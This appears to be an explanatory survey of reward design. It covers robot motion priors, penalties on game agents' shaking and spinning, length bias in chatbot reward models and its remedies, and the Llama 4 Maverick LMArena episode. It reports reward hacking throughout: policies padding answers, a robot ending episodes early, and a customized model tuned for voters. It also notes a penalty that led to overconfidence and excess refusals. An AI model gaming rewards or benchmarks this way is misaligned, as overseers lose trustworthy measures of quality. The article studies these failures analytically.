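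More surprisingly, the robot that imitated the dog was more energy-efficient at every speed than the one trained with hand-written terms, even though those terms penalize torque directly and the learned style reward has no term for energy. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that it picked up energy-efficient movements that dogs had evolved. The real robot also changed gait with speed, as animals do, switching from a pace to a canter when its commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

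The main advantage of demonstrations over penalties is that they teach behaviour nobody listed as a requirement, such as the change of gait. A penalty covers one fault that somebody has noticed and expressed as a formula. A recording contains many properties of good movement at once, including some its users could not have named. Developers of language models similarly use written demonstrations to keep a model's reasoning readable.

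Demonstrations can also help a robot find a workable behaviour. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) argue in their survey, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, that this benefit gets too little attention because people value demonstrations mainly for looking natural. A robot with many joints has an enormous number of movements to try, most of them useless, and demonstrations direct its early attempts toward plausible ones. When rewards are sparse, penalties can make a workable behaviour harder to find, as the driving and robot-control experiments with penalized actions showed.

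### Limits of learning from recordings

The recordings need not contain every movement the robot will make. Escontrela and colleagues' robot followed speeds that the dog never moved at and steered through a course with sharp turns, because the discriminator judges only short transitions and the robot can combine them in new ways. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion*, used a motion prior to train a real humanoid to walk, goose-step and climb stairs, but switched it off for running and jumping. They did so because their recordings had few examples of such large, fast movements, and they expected the prior to turn running into something like a smooth fast walk.

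Their evidence for that expectation is weak. Their training curves compare goose-stepping trained with the prior to jumping trained without it, so they don't isolate the prior's effect on either gait. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint with a motion prior, and it ran 100 metres on an athletics track at an average of 7.14 metres per second. Their style reward used recordings of running and had a weight of only 0.2, compared with Escontrela and colleagues' 0.65. Whether a prior limits performance probably depends on how well the recordings match the task and how heavily the designer weights the style reward.

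When Huang and colleagues trained one discriminator on recordings of standing, turning in place, walking and running, the robot stopped turning in place and simply stood. Standing was also in the recordings, so the discriminator did not penalize it. The team fixed this by using a separate discriminator for each skill. They also had to keep the style reward from going below zero, because the robot otherwise learned to end its training episodes early to avoid accumulating negative scores.

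Training can also fail. Peng and colleagues describe adversarial learning as "notoriously unstable", and Li and colleagues single out two common failures. In discriminator saturation, the discriminator becomes too good too early. Every movement the robot makes then gets a D near −1 and a style reward near zero, so the robot can't learn which attempts are slightly better. In mode collapse, the robot settles on a few recorded movements that reliably fool the discriminator and doesn't learn the others.

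Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, trace some of the saturation to retargeting, the conversion of motion from a person or animal to a robot's body. The converted motion may include feet that slide or sink into the ground, or movements beyond what the motors can do. The discriminator can recognize the recordings by these defects, which the robot can never reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second policy to follow the recordings as closely as the simulated physics allows, and use its movements as the discriminator's positive examples. In simulation, this prevented early saturation.

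A prior also conveys only the features its discriminator receives. Most discriminators receive positions and velocities, which describe how a movement looks. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with features such as momentum and the forces between feet and ground. The resulting humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with an ordinary adversarial motion prior, and recovered in about half the time.

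### Motion priors in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, Li and colleagues called learning from demonstrations a widely adopted strategy in robotics and animation. Adversarial motion priors have become a standard tool for legged robots and a standard baseline for newer methods. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes using them on a top-heavy humanoid that has to walk without vision.

Demonstrations have not replaced hand-written reward terms, although the title of Escontrela and colleagues' paper might suggest that they have. Huang and colleagues' sprinter still had penalties for energy use, abrupt commands and breaches of the joint and torque limits. Wu and colleagues combined their prior with penalties for jerky commands, joint speed and torque. In *PALO*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Escontrela and colleagues' style reward without any animal data. They trained a four-legged robot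 on flat ground with hand-written terms, including penalties, then recorded its gait and used the recording as the demonstration for rougher terrain.

Some newer methods drop the discriminator. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) first trains a generative model on human motion and then freezes it. During the robot's training, *FMP* blends random noise into the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement and has the model restore a clean movement from the mixture. The result resembles what the robot was doing but is closer to human motion, and the robot earns reward for staying near it. Because the model is frozen, it cannot become a stronger opponent as training goes on. Engineers can also look at the target movement directly. *RuN* (2025) credits an earlier method of this kind with more natural and stable motion than adversarial priors give.

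Cheng and colleagues also address bad timing, which imitation alone cannot correct. A perfectly human tennis swing is useless at the wrong moment. They gave their prior the ball's target and the time until contact, and a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes. The policy did not learn both strokes from the task reward alone, or from a version of the prior without this information.

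### Game agents that shake and spin

A game character has no motors to overheat, so it can move strangely without physical damage. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes this in Banana Collector, a simple 3D game in which an agent gains a point for each yellow banana it touches and loses one for each blue banana. Agents trained on the score did well, but they kept shaking from side to side and spinning on the spot, which human players found unsettling. Ho and colleagues also saw shaking in a demonstration video of a well-known agent for the shooting game Quake III Arena.

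Ho and colleagues consider shaking and spinning effective ways for an agent to search its surroundings, and they think an agent needs some shaking to collect bananas well. Human players shake and spin less because it tires them. The researchers could have trained their agents on recordings of human play, but they worried that this would require a lot of data and limit the agents to the players' skill level, so they defined the unwanted behaviour and penalized it instead.

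The shaking cost is the number of times the agent reverses between left and right in its last eight actions, ignoring pauses, divided by seven, the largest possible count. For example, the sequence left, pause, right, right, left, pause, pause, left contains two reversals and costs 2/7. The spinning cost adds one whenever the agent turns a full circle.

### Reversing the constraint

The standard way to restrain an agent is to train it to maximize its score while keeping the unwanted behaviour below a fixed limit. The designer must decide in advance how much shaking to allow, but nobody knows the right limit before running experiments. If the limit is too strict, the agent may never learn to play.

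Ho and colleagues reversed the roles. If V is the agent's expected score and C its expected behavioural cost, their method, ABC-RL, aims to

minimize C, subject to V ≥ 0.8 × V_max,

where V_max is the best score that an agent achieves without any penalty. A designer can measure V_max, so the only judgement left is how much of the score to give up for better behaviour.

To see how this becomes a training rule, write V_th for the threshold 0.8 × V_max and attach a multiplier λ to any shortfall from it. The agent then minimizes

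C + λ (V_th − V).

Since V_th is fixed, this is equivalent to maximizing

V − C/λ.

The penalty on shaking and spinning thus has a weight of 1/λ. While the score is below the threshold, λ grows and the penalty weakens. Once the score passes the threshold, λ shrinks and the penalty strengthens. A variant called AB-CPO updates λ in this way. The main version of ABC-RL uses a simpler formula that behaves similarly,

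weight = W / (1 + exp(−(V_avg − V_th)/h)),

where W is the largest weight allowed, V_avg is the average score over the last ten games and h sets how gradual the change is. If V_max is 100 and h is 5, an agent averaging 60 points faces about 2% of the full penalty. At the threshold of 80 it faces half, and at 90 points about 88%.

CATS, the smoothing method for robots, also starts with a weak penalty, but strengthens it on a fixed schedule. ABC-RL ties the penalty to the agent's results and relaxes it if the score drops. It aims for a threshold score but doesn't guarantee it, because half the penalty still applies at the threshold and some applies below it.

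### Scores with less shaking

Ho and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Banana Collector, three times each, and recorded 80 games by eight human players for comparison.

| Player | Score | Shaking | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Highest | High | High |
| Fixed penalty weight of 1 | Lowest of the four agents | Almost none | About as high as with no penalty by the end |
| ABC-RL | Slightly below the highest | Much reduced | Almost none |
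| AB-CPO | Slightly below the highest | Lower than ABC-RL, similar to humans | Almost none |
| Humans | Below all four agents | Low | Almost none |

Under the fixed penalty, the shaking cost was so large compared with the rest of the reward that the agent concentrated on eliminating it, collected fewer bananas and went on spinning. The problem was how the costs were weighted, since ABC-RL and AB-CPO used the same costs and reduced both shaking and spinning with little loss of score.

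The team then tried four games from DMLab-30, a set of 3D environments. In a game about collecting objects and another about finding keys for locked doors, ABC-RL scored about as well as the unpenalized agent and barely shook or spun. In a laser-tag game, the unpenalized agent mostly stopped shaking and spinning through ordinary training, presumably because the habit didn't help against opponents.

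In the fourth game, the ABC-RL agent ended up scoring lower than the unpenalized agent. It had to find a hidden platform and remember where it was, and the search required looking around. Each time the agent began to score well, its penalty rose, it stopped looking around, and its score fell again. Because the behaviour that looked like a tic was part of the skill, no adjustment of the penalty's weight could suppress one and keep the other.

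### Judging by eye

Ho and colleagues compared their agents with people only on the score and two costs they had defined themselves. An agent could match human players on all of these and still look wrong. Asking people is a more direct test. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 judges pairs of videos in which a character ran to a target in a commercial 3D game, and asked which was more likely to be human. Both agents they tested reached the target reliably. One received only numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal, and the other also received a coarse depth image. Judges identified the human 77% of the time against the first agent and 84% of the time against the second.

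These judgements are less consistent than you would expect from the averages. When the judges compared the two agents directly, they usually chose the one with the depth image as more human-like, even though it had been easier to tell from a real person. One group of judges chose it 78% of the time and the other 62%. Devlin and colleagues suspect that what the judges had already seen affected their later choices.

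Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, used the same test to check whether fixing visible faults would be enough to make an agent pass as human. They saw three problems in the two agents: wild camera swings and sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They added a penalty for each and gave the agent a finer choice of turning angles. The new agent took about as long to reach the target as the old ones, roughly 12 seconds. The median judge picked out the human in 83% of trials against the old agents and in 50%, the rate expected from guessing, against the new one.

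This is good evidence that a few simple corrections can remove most of the behaviour that identifies a player as an AI, at least in a narrow task like running to a target. The experiment does not separate the effects of the penalties and the finer turns. Each judge saw only six pairs of short videos, and longer viewing might reveal other habits.

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations into categories. Judges mentioned smooth movement, apparent purpose, avoiding obstacles and responding to the surroundings, and some could only say that one video felt more natural. They cited the same qualities for both players, treating their presence as human-like and their absence as machine-like. This work began with *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022), which studied hundreds of judgements of an agent that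 people could not reliably tell from a human.

Human judges are too slow and expensive to consult throughout training, so Devlin and colleagues also built automated ones. They trained six kinds of network to distinguish human recordings from agent recordings, then compared the results with human judgments. The best two, which used only the character's position over time, agreed with the majority of human judges on 85% of the human–agent pairs, and the worst agreed on 58%. Networks that used video did less well than the best two, probably because they had memorized details of a small training set.

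None of the six networks did well at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like. Developers need that judgement because they improve an agent by comparing one imperfect version with the next. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a network as a reward, since an agent could learn to exploit its weaknesses. Adversarial motion priors reduce that risk by continually retraining the discriminator on the robot's latest movements, but this retraining also makes these priors unstable.

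## Chat answers that grow longer, and what length penalties change

Like the trained judges of game agents, reward models have weaknesses that a policy can exploit. One of the first that chatbot developers encountered was that reward models gave longer answers higher scores. Several early studies of preference training reported that answers got longer, but most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the learning algorithm they used.

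Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement was just length. They trained models based on Llama-7B, a small model of the time, on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote one good and one bad reply on purpose. PPO increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

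Singhal and colleagues then grouped the answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Better scores at the same length accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the length limit.

### A reward for length alone

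Next, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of the target length earns 1 and an answer half as long earns 0.5. Each cell below gives the share of comparisons in which simulated judges, built from language models, preferred the result to the model before PPO, followed by the average length in tokens.

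| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% / 230 | 58% / 257 | 63% / 94 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% / 118 | 59% / 252 | 64% / 98 |
| Length formula without a KL penalty | 53% / 167 | 58% / 248 | 51% / 163 |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% / 141 | 57% / 249 | 52% / 117 |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the gain from the learned reward model. On WebGPT and RLCD, the judges preferred the length formula with a KL penalty to the two methods in the bottom rows, even though those methods produced longer answers, so length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The answers may well have improved, but the learned reward model contributed little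 beyond what a word count could.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The preference data favoured length only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the reward models trained on this data scored eight answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on average, respectively.

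To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair. On most pairs, the model barely distinguished the two answers, so it had learned little from those pairs. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including in the great majority of cases where it was wrong. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from noisy data, and a small set of easy examples may have dominated the training.

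Policy training can turn judges' weak preference for longer answers into a chatbot that almost always writes them. Suppose a reward model learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. With the KL penalty Singhal and colleagues used (β = 0.04), the odds of the longer answer rise at the optimum by a factor of exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the policy would then give the longer one 99.7% of the time, though real training stops short of the optimum.

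The team tried to remove the bias at several points, in one case by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy averaged only 148 tokens and beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

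Changes to PPO itself, such as a stronger KL penalty or a direct penalty on length, usually made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but never as short as they were before training. Training with the length penalty failed on two of the three datasets.

### Why GRPO makes long wrong answers cheap

Length can also grow for a reason unrelated to judges. Developers often train reasoning models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

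The standard version also divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of length bias. Consider two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1:

| Length of the wrong answer | Penalty per token |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one, so long wrong answers are more likely to persist. For correct answers, training favours brevity, because an advantage of +1 gives each token +0.01 in the short answer and +0.001 in the long one.

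Both wrong answers earn the same score, so the habit comes from the optimizer, and correcting the reward model would not remove it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that the division may explain some of the steady growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. Several popular open-source versions of PPO also include the division, although the algorithm's definition does not.

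How much this matters in practice is less clear. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct ones, as the argument predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones when GRPO trained a small Qwen3 model, but difficult questions could cause both the length and the errors. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at about 212 tokens and lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295. That test used only 100 school mathematics problems, so the 5% increase could be chance.

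*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is usually modest in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers push length in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. On this account, a model that gets most answers right drifts toward short answers, and one that gets most wrong drifts toward long answers. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

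Two simple changes can remove this bias. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight, and Dr. GRPO removes the division by each answer's length. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such fixed rules heuristic and lets the model learn the weighting instead. Removing the bias may do little for accuracy. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with an unbiased version of GRPO, the performance trends stayed the same.

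### Controlling for length in evaluation and in DPO

One response to wordy chatbots is to adjust for length when comparing them. AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model judges chat answers, has a length-controlled version that estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The public voting site in the next section makes a similar adjustment for style.

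Length control makes it harder to climb a ranking by padding answers, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model was told to write at different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%. A fairer ranking also doesn't shorten answers unless developers use it to choose between models.

Another option is to put a length term in the training objective. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the KL formula shows that every policy has an implied reward,

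β log(p(y)/q(y)),

plus a constant for each prompt, where p is the trained policy's probability for an answer and q the reference model's. A version called R-DPO in effect subtracts a fixed amount from this reward for every token.

According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, the study that introduced R-DPO found that ordinary DPO's implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the training data, but substantially on answers written by the trained policy. R-DPO's length penalty shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

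In one setting on a summarization task, the length term also reduced the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. R-DPO's developers described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

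Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain why subtracting a length penalty from the reward often damages performance. The policy can raise its reward by writing less, whether or not the answer is good. GRPO's use of group averages makes this worse. If every answer to a hard question earns 0 before the penalty, the rewards after it differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges those differences to full size however small the penalty was, so the policy learns only to be brief from that question. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a penalty reduced task performance at every strength they tried.

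Their alternative, GR3, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length/average length).

The average length is taken over the group of answers to the same prompt, so answers to a question that needs a long answer can be longer for the same penalty. With α = 0.33, the value they chose, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.77 for an answer half the average length, 0.68 at the average and 0.54 at twice the average. A reward of 0 stays at 0 however short the answer is.

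They run a short trial at the start of training and set α to the largest value at which an answer of top quality and average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. They also leave out groups in which every answer earns the maximum, since only length would distinguish those answers.

Li and colleagues tested GR3 on two Qwen3 chat models. Each cell gives the benchmark score followed by the average length in tokens.

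| Model and benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 / 1,139 | 85.8 / 2,374 | 85.9 / 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 / 737 | 33.9 / 1,993 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 / 778 | 53.5 / 1,670 | 55.8 / 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 kept them at 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher. On AlpacaEval, plain GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller model's answers and lowered its score below its starting level.

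GR3 also worked in mathematics, where a checker supplied the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 scored 46.9% on the 2025 AIME competition using 8,582 tokens per answer, compared with 44.7% using 12,540 tokens when trained with plain GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter.

These are the best results among the remedies here, and they show that a chatbot can score higher on these benchmarks without writing longer answers. But the chat comparison covers only scores and token counts, so it would not detect changes in other traits, such as how confident the answers sound.

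### When reward models penalize long answers

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that this can reverse the bias. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because an answer can become much longer and still be correct. For each problem, a Llama model supplied three answers: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words).

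Fein and colleagues then measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer above the incorrect one. If length did not matter, concise and verbose versions of the correct answer would win equally often. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually ranked it first when it was verbose. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias, ranking the correct answer first less often when it was verbose and sometimes scoring a shorter wrong answer above it.

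Some penalty for wordiness is reasonable, because few people want a 477-word solution to a school problem, but a long correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

The direction of the bias can depend on the task. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a family whose developers curated the data to remove the preference for length. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.13 with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and plain GRPO easily exploited this correlation.

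Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. They average its internal activations for verbose answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then replace each activation h with

h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that points along p. This narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, the older model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

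### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length can cause a different problem elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on general chat prompts, using the same Skywork reward model as Li and colleagues. They subtracted λ from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models at each setting.

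They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how confident it is. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row gives the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
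|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the models also got many more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in their answers. Training without the penalty did not have this effect, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem and considered the penalty a success.

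Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from the reward redirects optimization toward another. They attribute the change to reward models' tendency to score confident answers above hedged ones, combined with a length penalty that further favours dropping hedges. They did not test this explanation directly.

Most of the growth in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. A preference for confident wording would not obviously make a model worse at recalling facts, so the penalty may also have done damage in some other way.

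The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at λ = 4 may be due to chance. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers.

Lamparth and colleagues cite another study in which a similar length penalty led to a different side effect. The models began to refuse too many requests, although the study did not compare their refusals with those of an unpenalized model. Win rates still declined late in training.

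A length penalty might also affect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be at fault, and found that answers endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty could therefore favour agreement, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

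### Why a correction passes its own audit

Many methods for removing a bias follow the same steps. A developer takes a fixed set of answers, the audit set, and fits the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of measurable features:

score = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder.

The fit chooses the weights so that the remainder has no linear relationship with any of the features. The developer then removes the length term:

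corrected score = score − g₁ × length.

Lamparth and colleagues call this a projection. If the developer repeats the fit on the same answers, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction always passes this test because it subtracts exactly what the test measures.

However, the policy learns from its own answers rather than from the audit set, and length, confidence and quality may be related differently in those answers. On them, the weight on length is generally not zero, and the other weights may differ too.

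Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. They had five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers together, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the best answer is chosen only from answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K.

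The effect on quality was small and inconsistent. Compared with the uncorrected reward models, the length-controlled win rate rose slightly for two models, fell slightly for two and stayed about the same for one. Fein and colleagues' method did better, moving the correlation within prompts toward zero for all five models and improving the win rate for four, but the fifth won only 46.2% of its comparisons.

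### What an audit cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the trained policy's true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets also changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
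| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 experiment as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality. The classification can also depend on the audit set, because a correction fitted to human judgments may differ from one fitted to a language model's.

They then prove that no score calculated on the audit set can reliably distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality. The reward model adds the three together, although only quality matters. The three are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality.

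Now suppose that in the starting model's own answers, length has a correlation of a with confidence and b with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. All three follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), which shifts the averages of a normal distribution without changing its shape. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the correction changes the averages by

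−1/β for length, −a/β for confidence and −b/β for quality.

Each trait moves in proportion to its correlation with length. Four starting models then give four different outcomes:

| a | b | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
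| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same audit set, reward model and correction, so the audit scores are all the same. Confidence falls in the two middle rows because the example makes longer answers more confident. If hedging makes answers longer, a is negative and the correction raises confidence, which also rose in the training experiment.

The proof depends on the audit answers differing from what the starting model would write. A developer who knows β and audits the starting model's answers can estimate what training will do by giving each answer a weight of exp(reward/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

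### Checking the retrained model

The remedy is to test the policy that the corrected reward produces. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run with that reward or using it to choose the best of many sampled answers. Developers should then measure at least the output's length, confidence and sycophancy, assess its quality separately, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The test should cover at least two unrelated starting models, because the proof shows that the starting model alone can change the outcome.

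Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because changing their scale changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements on the trained policies are enough to identify the outcome if they cover true quality and every relevant spurious feature. In practice nobody has a complete list of such features or, for open-ended answers, a perfect measure of quality. A good result therefore means only that the correction did not shift the bias to any feature the developer measured.

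They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation:

- Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. For two of these, including Fein and colleagues' method, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
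- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the trait that changed in the length experiment. Many of these methods may still work as intended, since the review found missing measurements far more often than harm.

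## Lists, bold type and emoji: Llama 4 Maverick on a public voting site

Surface features other than length can also win votes for a chatbot's answer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download, and promoted it with a result from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models.

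When Meta launched Maverick, it reported "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,440 points in a slightly earlier copy of the ranking on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A lead of 23 points means winning only about 53% of votes.

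Users noticed that the downloadable model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the version on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on April 12 that the downloadable model came 32nd when the site added it to the ranking.

LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, but gives no counts. LMArena said the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also changed its rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the old rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

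### Separating style from strength

LMArena already had a way to estimate how much a model owed to its presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had introduced it in August 2024 under the name style control. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, with one strength s for each chatbot. Style control adds terms for four differences between the two answers: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that A beats B becomes

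1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))),

where each z is a difference in style and each g is the weight that voters appear to give it. For length,

z = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B).

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths expresses the difference relative to the size of the answers. A 20-token difference comes to 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

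Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and A always writes 600 tokens with three lists while B writes 200 tokens with one list. Under the ordinary model, A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is about 70 points on the site's scale. Both z values are 0.5. If the weights are 0.6 for length and 0.1 for lists (invented numbers), style accounts for 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 of A's lead. The remaining 0.06 is worth about 10 points, so A would win only 51% of votes if both wrote in the same style.

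The votes between these two models could not determine the weights. A's answers are always longer by the same proportion, so any advantage A has could come from either length or strength. The weights have to be estimated from battles in which models depart from their usual length and formatting.

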